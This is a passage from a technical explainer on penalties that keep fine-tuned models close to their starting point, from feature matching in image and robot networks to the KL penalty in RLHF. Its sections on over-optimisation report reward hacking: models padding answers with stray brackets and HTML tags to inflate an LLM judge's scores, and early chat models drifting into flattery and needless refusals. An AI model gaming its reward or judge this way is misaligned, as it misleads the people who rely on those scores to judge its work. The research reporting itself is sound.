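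The extra memory and computation come mainly from the frozen copy of the starting model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the copy takes up another 14 GB of memory at 16-bit precision. An engineer training low-rank adapters doesn't need a separate copy, because switching the adapters off restores the starting model. The extra forward pass through the starting model adds up to about a third to the computation of a training step, since backpropagation takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass. Anchor inputs from outside the fine-tuning data require more computation, because the current model must also run forward and backward passes on them.

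Storing activations also takes a lot of memory. A language model with 32 layers and 4,096 features per token produces 262 million numbers for a 2,000-token text, which take up half a gigabyte. This is one reason to compare only some layers or tokens.

### From small students to anchored networks

Feature matching was first a way of compressing networks. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, trained a thin, deep "student" network with help from a wider, shallower "teacher." They chose a middle layer in each and minimised

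½‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

where u is the teacher's activation, v is the student's, and r is a small extra network, the regressor, which learns alongside the student. They needed r because the student's layer was narrower than the teacher's, but it also makes the match looser, since the student's features can take any form from which r can reconstruct the teacher's. After this stage they dropped the feature loss and trained the whole student on the labels and the teacher's output probabilities.

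On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a 19-layer student with 2.5 million parameters scored 91.6%, compared with 90.2% for its 9-million-parameter teacher. Romero and colleagues warned that matching the teacher's features at a deeper layer makes the student less flexible and can over-regularise it. Their student started from random weights and had to learn the teacher's features, whereas in anchored fine-tuning the network already has the features and the penalty stays on throughout training.

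Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, proposed a later compression method that compares only attention maps, which show where in an image a network responds most strongly. They trained the student to imitate the teacher's maps and reported consistent improvements across several datasets and architectures.

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *DELTA*, used feature matching to fine-tune image networks on small datasets. They argued that L2-SP constrains the wrong thing, because deep networks are so redundant that very different weights can produce the same behaviour. Their penalty compares feature maps, the grids of activations that each convolutional filter produces, and gives each filter j its own weight:

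Σⱼ Wⱼ(x) · ‖FMⱼ(x) − FMⱼ⁰(x)‖²

To find Wⱼ, the weight for filter j, DELTA trains a new head on the frozen starting network, switches off one filter at a time, and records how much the loss on the new task rises for each image. A softmax turns these rises into weights. The penalty therefore restricts changes most for the filters that already help with the new task and lets the others change more freely.

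On six datasets with a ResNet-101, L2-SP and feature matching without filter weights both averaged 85.3%. Adding the filter weights raised the feature-matching average by 0.7 points. So in this experiment, moving the penalty from the network's weights to its features made no difference to the average, and the gain came from choosing which features to keep. Results with a second network, Inception-V3, were less consistent. On indoor scenes, unweighted matching beat L2-SP by 2.3 points and the filter weights added another 1.2, but on dog breeds L2-SP beat both versions.

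Li, Xiong and colleagues also measured how far each filter's weights had moved. About 90% of the filters had moved further under DELTA than under L2-SP, and a few had moved very far. The researchers suggest that the network was reusing filters that had been inactive on the new images. Reusing them helps with the new task but can damage the network's other abilities, since a filter that is useless for recognising dogs may be needed for recognising traffic signs. EWC instead protects the weights that mattered for the old task. The DELTA experiments tested accuracy only on the new task, so they don't show what the reused filters did before.

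### LDIFS and the CLIP experiments

Mukhoti and colleagues designed LDIFS to preserve old abilities. They used CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder, a transformer that cuts each picture into 49 patches and adds one summary token. At each of five depths, LDIFS flattens the activations, 50 tokens of 768 features, into one vector of 38,400 numbers and scales it to unit length. It joins the five into a vector of 192,000 numbers. The penalty is the squared distance between the current model's vector and the starting model's, averaged over the fine-tuning images. Memory limits kept them from comparing every layer. Storing the starting model's vectors in advance would avoid running that model again during fine-tuning, but at 32-bit precision they would take up 15 GB for the satellite photographs of EuroSAT and about a terabyte for ImageNet.

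They fine-tuned the encoder separately on each of ten datasets with a penalty coefficient of 10, which had done best on validation data from the fine-tuning tasks. They then measured concept forgetting on the other datasets (seven after fine-tuning on ImageNet, eight otherwise). In the results below, all three methods train the head first.

| Fine-tuned on | New-task accuracy: plain | New-task accuracy: L2-SP | New-task accuracy: LDIFS | Change elsewhere: plain | Change elsewhere: L2-SP | Change elsewhere: LDIFS |
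|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 85.0% | 83.9% | 85.3% | −0.63 | +0.47 | −0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.2% | −0.81 | +1.16 | +1.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.4% | 86.9% | 89.0% | −0.11 | +1.03 | +0.86 |
| DTD (textures) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 75.3% | −1.76 | +0.01 | +0.53 |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 98.9% | 98.2% | 98.2% | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 97.8% | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
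| MNIST (digits) | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.5% | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| RESISC45 (aerial) | 95.6% | 94.1% | 95.1% | −2.27 | +0.66 | +0.90 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.5% | 96.5% | 97.0% | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| ImageNet | 82.1% | 80.8% | 82.2% | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 |

On average, probe accuracy on other datasets fell by 2.59 points with plain fine-tuning and rose by 0.29 with L2-SP and 0.86 with LDIFS. EuroSAT, MNIST and SVHN account for about nine tenths of LDIFS's advantage over L2-SP. On the other seven datasets, the two penalties preserve old concepts about equally well, though L2-SP does better on Cars and CIFAR-100. LDIFS has a more consistent advantage in learning the new task, where it beats L2-SP on nine datasets and by a point on average. The main benefit of the feature penalty is therefore that it interferes less with learning the new task while giving similar protection to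 old concepts.

Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a few tenths mean little. L2-SP may also have been at some disadvantage because its penalty was part of the loss, so AdamW would have rescaled the penalty's gradient.

Matching the starting features perfectly would leave accuracy unchanged, so any gain must come from feature changes that the penalty still allowed. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, the average change of +1.32 points includes gains of 3.0 points on house numbers, 2.7 on textures and 2.0 on traffic signs, but only 0.1 on handwritten digits. Training on satellite photographs apparently improved some features that are useful for other tasks. The effect isn't symmetric, since fine-tuning on house numbers with LDIFS lowered accuracy on satellite images by 0.8 points.

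Mukhoti and colleagues tracked how far the weights and the features moved from their starting values during training. LDIFS moved the weights further than L2-SP did, but kept the features closest to the originals of all the methods they tried. The quadratic approximation predicts this, since a feature penalty lets the weights drift in directions that have little effect on the activations. Anchoring on satellite photographs alone also preserved the features of everyday objects and traffic signs, perhaps because the same low-level features (edges, colours, textures) respond to all of these images. Anchor inputs that use fewer of the network's features, such as plain text on a white background, might generalise less well.

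Mukhoti and colleagues also tried LDIFS on the last layer alone. Forgetting after fine-tuning on EuroSAT was clearly worse, and the features from the five depths drifted much further from the starting ones. The less-forgetting learning of Jung and colleagues (2016), an older method, also matches only the last layer. When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned on SVHN, then CIFAR-10, then RESISC45, less-forgetting learning lost 3.2 points on SVHN and an average of 3.8 on six datasets outside the sequence. L2-SP lost 4.5 on SVHN and nothing on the other six. LDIFS lost 0.4 on SVHN and gained 0.1 on the other six.

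The result also holds beyond one version of CLIP. Nine pretrained models from four families, each fine-tuned on ImageNet, all forgot less with LDIFS than with L2-SP, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. The gap was largest for a masked autoencoder, a model pretrained to fill in missing parts of images, but that model still lost 0.9 points with LDIFS. Within each family, larger models forgot less whatever the method.

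### When exact matching is too strict

If fine-tuning rotated a layer so that every activation vector turned by 60°, a refitted linear probe would score the same as before, but the normalised squared distance from the original features would be 1. With LDIFS's coefficient of 10, that distance would add at least 2 to the loss if the penalty averaged over its five depths, and at least 10 if it summed them. By comparison, guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3.

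It is less clear how much this matters in practice. When a network starts with the original features, there is no particular reason for fine-tuning to rotate them all, so a penalty that prevents rotation may do little harm. Sometimes exact matching is also the goal. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) is about a text encoder that finds relevant skills for language-model agents. Ordinary fine-tuning with low-rank adapters made the encoder forget, and one of the four remedies the paper considers penalises the squared distance between each skill's current embedding and its original one. In a retrieval system, embeddings that stay close to their original values remain comparable with those already stored in an index. Rotating the new embeddings would break this comparison.

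Where nothing depends on the exact coordinates, a looser penalty can preserve the relations between examples instead. A simple version would compare the cosine similarity of every pair of inputs under the two models:

Σᵢⱼ (cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) − cos(hᵢ⁰, hⱼ⁰))²

Like CKA, this ignores rotations and uniform rescaling.

For each image in a batch, *Proxy-FDA* finds the nearest neighbours in the starting model's feature space. A loss on the current features then pulls those neighbours together and pushes the other images away, weighting each pair by its original similarity. A small generator network also generates synthetic feature vectors, called "proxies," inside and outside each neighbourhood, because a small fine-tuning set has too few real ones.

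On the same ten tasks, fine-tuning with the neighbourhood penalty raised probe accuracy on other tasks by an average of 1.39 points without proxies and 1.54 with them, compared with 0.86 for LDIFS. Accuracy on the new task was also slightly higher. The average change was positive for all ten datasets, including Cars and SVHN, where it had been negative with LDIFS. Training took 7% longer without proxies and 17% longer with them. On EuroSAT, features moved further from their starting positions under the neighbourhood penalty than under LDIFS, yet the network forgot less, so squared feature distance is evidently an imperfect measure of what a network has retained.

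Part of this gain may not come from looser matching. The neighbourhood loss isn't at its minimum at the starting model, so from the first step it makes neighbours more alike and non-neighbours less alike. The resulting tighter clusters can be easier for a linear probe to separate. The method also uses batches specially built from similar-looking classes. The LDIFS figures in the comparison are identical to those that Mukhoti and colleagues published, so LDIFS presumably didn't use those batches.

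Another way to loosen the penalty is to protect only some directions in activation space. If the rows of a matrix P are the directions worth keeping, the penalty becomes

λ‖P(h − h⁰)‖²

When P contains a linear probe's weights, the method penalizes only changes that would alter the probe's scores. FD-Align (Song et al., 2023) uses a related principle. According to *Proxy-FDA*, it trains a classifier for spurious features, which shouldn't decide the label, and keeps that classifier's output constant during fine-tuning. This significantly improved out-of-distribution accuracy. Any such method is limited because someone has to know in advance which directions matter, and a general-purpose model has far more concepts than anyone has probes for.

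### Robot policies

Much of the recent work on feature penalties concerns robots. Engineers build a vision-language-action model by taking a network that processes images and text and fine-tuning it on demonstrations of a robot arm. The demonstrations are few and repetitive, so forgetting is easy to see. One arm trained to pick up a green mug reached for it 90% of the time even when instructed to take the pink one.

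That example comes from *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (Dalal, Patel and colleagues, 2026). Their method, Anchor-Align, penalises the mean squared difference between the model's features and those of a frozen copy, at every layer of the language model and for all image and text tokens. It leaves out the tokens that carry the robot's actions, because those have no pretrained meaning to preserve. A second loss trains the model to name the direction of each movement in words. The researchers tested a model with half a billion parameters on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes the instructions or the scene after training.

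| Method | Reworded instruction | Swapped objects | Swapped positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.1% | 89.6% | 2.3% | 61.0% |
| Frozen vision-language network | 56.0% | 73.4% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Weight penalty (MAPS) | 93.0% | 90.2% | 11.6% | 64.9% |
| Anchor-Align | 97.0% | 96.2% | 22.6% | 71.9% |

Freezing the network preserves its features perfectly but gives the worst results, because the pretrained features alone aren't enough to control an arm. Anchor-Align also beat the weight penalty on LIBERO-Plus, which varies things like lighting and camera angle, by 90.3% to 86.3%. But the anchor can't account for the whole difference, since LAP, a rival method that has the model describe its movements in language, reached 66.9% on LIBERO-PRO without a feature anchor. The anchored robot also still usually fails when objects change places, with a success rate of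 22.6%.

The effect of a feature penalty depends on its target as well as its form. Some robotics teams match the model's features to those of an outside vision network, hoping to add knowledge of depth or geometry. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure*, tested eleven such networks on the pretrained robot policy π₀.₅ across 16 simulated tasks. None raised success in familiar scenes by more than a point, and all lowered it by 10 to 39 points when the scenes contained distracting objects and new textures and lighting. With VGGT, a network for 3D geometry, the policy was 5 points ahead in familiar scenes early in training. That lead was gone by 25,000 steps, and by 50,000 the policy was 13 points behind in altered scenes.

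To explain the damage, they tested whether situations that a network represents as similar call for similar actions. Every outside network scored lower on this test than π₀.₅, so matching pulled the policy toward features less suited to control. Across 14 targets, the score correlated at 0.87 with success in altered scenes. That figure calls for some caution because the targets include deliberate extremes, such as an untrained network and a policy that had practised on the altered scenes. In familiar scenes the correlation was 0.49 and not statistically significant. But, as the explanation predicts, matching DINOv2 harmed π₀.₅ and helped OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that scored lower than DINOv2.

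Their experiments didn't include the starting model as a target. By their measure, it would be a safer choice than any of the outside networks. But the policy can't learn anything new from it, and a policy that improves during fine-tuning may eventually surpass it. Policies can also surpass outside targets, and Zhang and colleagues address this by switching the penalty off once the policy's own features have improved enough. On SmolVLA, a small robot policy, this matched continuous alignment with a third of the alignment training, and success was 4.6 points higher than with no alignment.

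## How do output penalties work, including the KL penalty in RLHF?

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, used an output penalty to teach an image classifier a new task without the old task's training data. Their network has one set of shared layers and two heads, an old one for (say) ImageNet's 1,000 categories and a new one for the new task. Before training, they ran every new-task image through the original network and recorded the old head's probabilities. They trained the new head alone first, then all the weights together, minimising

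new-task loss − λ Σᵢ pᵢ⁰ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ⁰ is the recorded probability of old category i, pᵢ is the current probability, and λ was 1 in most experiments. The images don't need to show any of the old categories, because even a photograph of a kitchen gets a probability for each of the 1,000 categories, and the penalty discourages changes to those probabilities.

Li and Hoiem took the square roots of both sets of probabilities and renormalised them before comparing them. This turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, which gives small probabilities more influence. Other reasonable losses did almost as well. The recorded outputs also take little storage, at 1,000 numbers per image for an ImageNet head, compared with 192,000 for LDIFS.

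The method did far better than plain fine-tuning on the old task, and in most experiments it also did better on the new one. Its results were close to those of training on both tasks' data together. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that new-task images may be a poor sample of the old task's domain. Another team independently developed an almost identical method, A-LTM, but concluded that the old data has to be kept. Li and Hoiem attribute the difference mainly to the choice of tasks. They began with a large dataset and added small ones, while the A-LTM experiments went from small datasets to large ones.

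This penalty constrains the shared features only loosely, because the old head keeps training and can compensate for changes in them. Less-forgetting learning, described earlier, freezes the old head as well as penalizing changes in the last-layer features. Li and Hoiem found that their own method learned the new task better than less-forgetting learning did, as expected from a looser constraint.

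### The KL penalty in RLHF

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities multiply into a distribution over whole responses, which are too many to list. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses rather than learning from a fixed set. It receives a reward for each, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In 2017, Jaques and colleagues used rewards based on music theory and penalised KL divergence from the starting model to limit how far training could change the model.

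Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model to predict the choices, then used RL to make GPT-2 write continuations that scored well. When the goal was positive sentiment, people preferred text from a model trained with 5,000 comparisons over the original model's text 88% of the time. When the goal was vivid description, they preferred it 86% of the time.

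RLHF still has this shape. The reference policy, the frozen model that the penalty pulls toward, is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which RL starts. In the notation of Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the current policy π, r is the reward, and

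KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses y that the current model writes. There are too many possible responses to compute this average exactly, but each sampled response gives an estimate. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which each model can compute in one pass.

Suppose a response has three tokens. The current model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and the reference policy gives them 0.4, 0.9 and 0.05. The log-ratios are 0.22, 0 and 1.39, and their sum is 1.61 nats (units of natural logarithm). With β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the response's reward by 0.16. The sum can be negative for a single response if the reference policy gives that response a higher probability than the current model does, but the average over all responses is never below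 zero.

Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 on the starting model's text, so β is the penalty per nat of KL divergence, measured in standard deviations of reward. They noticed that training runs with the same β could end at different KL divergences from the starting model. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β by at most 2% per update, raising it when the divergence was too high and lowering it when it was too low. One target was 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens. At that divergence, a typical continuation from the new model is about 3,000 times as likely under the new model as under the starting model.

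### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between two models is an average over the outputs of one of them, and its value depends on which one. RLHF averages over responses from the current model, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), the reverse KL. *Learning without Forgetting* weights each term by the starting model's probability, so its penalty equals the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), up to a constant.

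The two directions of the KL divergence penalise different changes. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two sensible answers, A and B, about half the time, and writes a particular piece of gibberish once in a million times.

| New policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 0.69 | infinite |
| A 45%, B 45%, gibberish 10% | 1.06 | 0.11 |

The reverse KL heavily penalizes text that the starting model would almost never write, but only lightly penalizes lost variety. The forward KL does the opposite. The reverse KL is convenient for RLHF because it can be estimated from the current model's responses, which training has to generate anyway. However, it lets a model drop half of its usual answers with only a small penalty.

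The KL penalty in RLHF compares the current model with the starting model on the RL prompts and the text the current model writes after them. That text shifts as the model changes, so if the model stops writing a certain kind of text, the penalty no longer covers it. The penalty also doesn't cover prompts outside the RL dataset. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model, lost performance on public language benchmarks during RLHF. According to Lambert, its developers fixed this by adding a second term to the objective to reward the model for predicting pretraining documents.

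### Where training settles

Because the KL penalty acts on probabilities, one can write down the exact policy that maximises the objective. For a given prompt, let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective, the terms in π_ref cancel and leave

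β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. So the optimum is π*, the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then renormalised.

For example, a prompt has two possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, the second response's weight becomes 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, against 0.9 for the first, so its probability rises to about 0.45. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the first response's probability falls nearly to zero.

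| Policy | Probability of second response | KL in nats | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Optimum for β = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Optimum for β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 | −0.15 | 0.77 |

At the optimum, reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response to a prompt. In the example with β = 0.5, it is 0.25 for both responses. Tang and colleagues' training method penalises any variation in this number across the responses to a prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to RL, also uses this property. The difference between two responses' rewards equals β times the difference between their log-ratios, so an engineer can fit the log-ratios, which still include the reference policy, directly to human preferences without a separate reward model.

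Two responses with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference policy. The formula can be read as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues for this reading, and the paper forms part of Korbak's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*. L2-SP also corresponds to a prior, but over weights rather than text. On the Bayesian reading, the penalty helps define the distribution that training is meant to reach. Without it, the best policy is to always give the highest-scoring response to each prompt, which is an odd goal for a language model even if the rewards are perfectly accurate.

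This objective contains no hidden states. The penalty's gradient reaches all the weights, but only through the output probabilities, so any two networks with the same output distribution get the same score, even if their activations differ. Keeping the outputs close may still limit internal change in practice.

### Fluency and over-optimisation

The most obvious use of the KL penalty is to keep text readable. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of product reviews as the reward. They note that maximising its score without a constraint would produce incoherent text, since the classifier only measures whether a review sounds positive. When people judged the continuations instead, they rated style, and the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

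The KL penalty also keeps the model's responses close to text on which the reward model is reliable. A reward model learns from responses that some earlier model wrote, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. The alternative, which is much more expensive, is to keep collecting human judgements as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues also did this, retraining the reward model 19 times during RL. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained with a fixed reward model, but retraining made no difference on the simpler style tasks.

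In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) summarises the result. The policy's score on the reward model used for training kept rising, while its score on a stronger "gold" reward model, which stood in for real quality, rose at first, peaked and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model does earn more reward on new prompts, but the reward no longer reflects what people want. In early chat models the symptoms included stock phrases, hedging, flattery and needless refusals.

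How well the KL penalty prevents this depends on how large the reward model's errors are. Suppose the reward model gives every sensible response 0 but mistakenly gives 12 to a string of gibberish that the reference policy would write with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰. The formula for the optimal policy gives the gibberish a weight of exp(−100 + 12/β), against about 1 for all the sensible responses together. This weight is e⁻⁴⁰ at β = 0.2, so the optimal policy almost never writes the gibberish, but it is e²⁰ at β = 0.1, so the optimal policy writes almost nothing else. Training may never find such a string, because RL can only reinforce what the model generates. But a penalty that works against small reward errors can still fail completely against one large error, and nobody knows in advance how large the errors are.

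Researchers disagree about how much the penalty helps in practice. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to reach that distance. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the Gao study for the view that the penalty slows training and may not improve the final model. Wang and colleagues argue that staying near the reference policy holds back useful improvements and leaves the faulty reward uncorrected. Their method has no KL penalty and instead adjusts the reward to hedge against plausible errors. In their tests it reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard RL algorithms.

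### Disputes over estimators

Averaging the log-ratio over sampled responses gives the right value for the KL divergence, but training needs the right gradient, and that is easier to get wrong. If the log-ratio is part of the reward, the RL update multiplies it by the gradient of the response's log-probability, and the average is the exact gradient of the reverse KL. An engineer may instead put an estimate directly into the loss and differentiate it while treating the sampled responses as fixed. The result then depends on the formula. Write w for the log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), and take the two-response example at β = 0.5, where the true divergence is 0.41:

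| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient as a loss term |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.41 | zero |
| w²/2 | 0.58 | that of the reverse KL |
| e⁻ʷ − 1 + w | 0.41 | that of the forward KL |

In the first row, differentiating w on fixed samples gives the gradient of the responses' log-probabilities, which averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1. The training dashboard would show a correct KL while the penalty only added noise. The second estimator gives the correct gradient even though its value is wrong. The third is accurate and never negative, but differentiating it this way pulls the model toward the starting model through the forward KL, which has the different effects described above.

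All of this assumes that the current model generates the responses. Large RL systems often use a slightly older copy instead, to keep the hardware busy. Tang and colleagues tested an extreme case on a small problem, drawing every response from the reference policy. Their own method, which penalises the squared log-ratio, converged to the optimal policy, but the usual KL-regularised update did not.

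A few rare responses with enormous log-ratios can also dominate a batch. A common fix is to clip the log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ, which Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. With rewards between 0 and 1, each response's contribution to the objective spans at most 1 + 2βτ, and the error from having a finite sample grows in proportion to that span. At β = 0.1, reducing τ from 20 to 5 cuts the span from 5 to 2. But a clipped penalty is no longer the KL divergence, and more data doesn't reduce the resulting error. They also cite experiments by other groups in which the choice of estimator materially affected training stability.

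### Dropping the penalty

Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used the KL penalty as of 2026. Practice is split in reasoning RL, where a program checks whether the model's answers to math or coding problems are correct. Ackermann and colleagues report that the 2025 recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two openly released model families, dropped the penalty so that the model could move further from the starting model, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. The argument for dropping it is that the checking program, unlike a learned reward model, doesn't become less accurate as the model's text becomes less familiar.

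Ackermann and colleagues tested this argument on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, with two small Qwen 2.5 models. They compared a rule-based reward with scores from a separate language model judge. Their alternative, gradient regularisation, uses no reference policy. It penalises large policy gradients, which steers training toward weights where small changes barely affect the reward. They theorise that exploitable errors occur at sharp peaks in the reward.

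| Method | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| RL without a penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| RL with a KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| RL with gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one. With the judge, the larger model ended far below its starting score when the penalty was removed. Unpenalised models filled their answers with stray brackets and HTML tags, which led the judge to score them too highly. The penalty also helped with a learned reward model. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, it raised the win rate compared with unpenalised RL from 12.8% to 16.9% for a 0.5B model, from 21.7% to 27.6% at 1.5B and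 from 44.2% to 52.8% at 3B.

Training can become unstable even when an exact checker provides the reward. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B Llama model on programming problems, with rewards from compiling the code and running unit tests. Without a constraint, the reward rose and then collapsed as the KL divergence increased sharply. With a fixed KL penalty, training stayed stable, but the reward and the divergence levelled off early. Both patterns also appeared on general chat prompts with a learned reward.

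Their replacement gives the reference model the current model's response, with an instruction to correct mistakes and copy everything else word for word. If the corrected version earns more reward, the current model trains on it. Good responses need few corrections, so they cause almost no pull, and the reward kept rising throughout training. As with gradient regularisation, the evidence comes from the people proposing the method. But both teams found that removing the KL penalty without replacing it can go badly wrong.

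The KL penalty can keep RL from correcting a model's mistakes, as a small experiment shows. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used RL to extend it to eight. Almost all of the written working could stay the same, but the model failed at a few "critical tokens," where it tended to treat the longer number as if it had the old length. RL raised the probability of the right token at these points, though the standard KL penalty often pulled that probability back to roughly its original level.

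They therefore multiplied the penalty at each token by a power of the starting model's certainty, measured by how concentrated its prediction is. The starting model was noticeably less certain at the critical tokens, so the weighted penalty let predictions change there and held the rest in place. Accuracy improved substantially. The method relies on the starting model being unsure where it is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that when it is confidently wrong, the weighted penalty discourages correcting the mistake.

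### Resetting the reference policy

A less drastic change is to keep the KL penalty but move its target. After a set number of steps, the engineer replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current model and carries on. Each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after i rounds the optimum is

π_ref(y) · exp(i · r(y)/β) / Z

which is what a single round would give with a coefficient of β/i. In the two-response example, five rounds at β = 0.5 take the second response from 0.10 to 0.45, 0.86, 0.98, 0.997 and finally 0.9996, the same as one round at β = 0.1.

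On paper, then, resets are just a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found that they can behave quite differently. They fine-tuned models to summarise Reddit posts and judged the results with a larger reward model. The table gives how often each model's summary beat the reference summary:

| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
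| Fixed KL penalty | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, they also tried a range of fixed coefficients, and none matched the resets. They attribute this to the policy settling into a flatter region late in each round, after the reward has stopped rising, where they say the reward model is more accurate. In their training curves, the reward model's error on the policy's own summaries fell along with the size of the gradient. But resets don't seem to be better in general. On AlpacaFarm, they were half a point better than a fixed penalty for the smallest model, half a point worse for the next and 3.6 points worse for the largest.

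Resetting the reference policy also changes what the penalty preserves. With a fixed reference, the model is penalized for its distance from the starting model throughout training. After a reset, the penalty measures distance only from the new reference, so it limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it ends up from the starting model. That may be harmless if the only aim is to keep training stable. It is a drawback if the model should keep its earlier behaviour, especially since KL divergence from the starting model also predicted how much a model forgot in experiments that Lambert describes.

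## Does staying close in one space keep the model close in the others?

A penalty limits movement only in the space where it measures distance, though engineers often hope it will also keep the rest of the model close to where it started. A network with two weights shows when this fails. It takes a number x, computes one hidden feature h = w·x, and outputs v·h. Suppose it starts at w = 2 and v = 1, so the feature and the output are both 2x.

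| New weights | Squared weight distance | New feature | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 4, v = 0.5 | 4.25 | 4x | 2x |
| w = 2.01, v = 1 | 0.0001 | 2.01x | 2.01x |
| w = 2, v = −1 | 4 | 2x | −2x |

Doubling w and halving v doubles the feature h without changing any output, so an output penalty stays at zero, whatever its strength. Reversing the sign of v reverses the sign of every output but leaves h unchanged, so a penalty on h doesn't prevent it. Moving w from 2 to 2.01 adds very little to the L2-SP penalty, but at x = 100 it changes both the feature and the output by 1.

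Now add a second input z with its own weight u, so that h = w·x + u·z, and let u start at zero. If z is zero in every anchor input, u doesn't affect the feature or output penalty. Training could raise u to 10 while both penalties stay at zero, and the feature would then be 10 higher than before on an input with z = 1. L2-SP would add 50λ to the loss for the same change in u. Gradient descent moves u only if z is nonzero in some of the fine-tuning examples, so this problem arises when the anchor inputs cover a narrower range than the fine-tuning data.

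### From weights to features and outputs

Closeness in weights does limit the other two distances, as long as the inputs are bounded. The trouble is how weak the limit becomes in a deep network. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, start from nearly the same toy network, f(x) = a·b·x, and show that the relative change in its output is at most

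(1 + |Δa|/|a|)(1 + |Δb|/|b|) − 1

If both weights change by 10%, the output changes by at most 21%. With sixteen such weights in a row, changing each by 10% can change the output by up to 359%.

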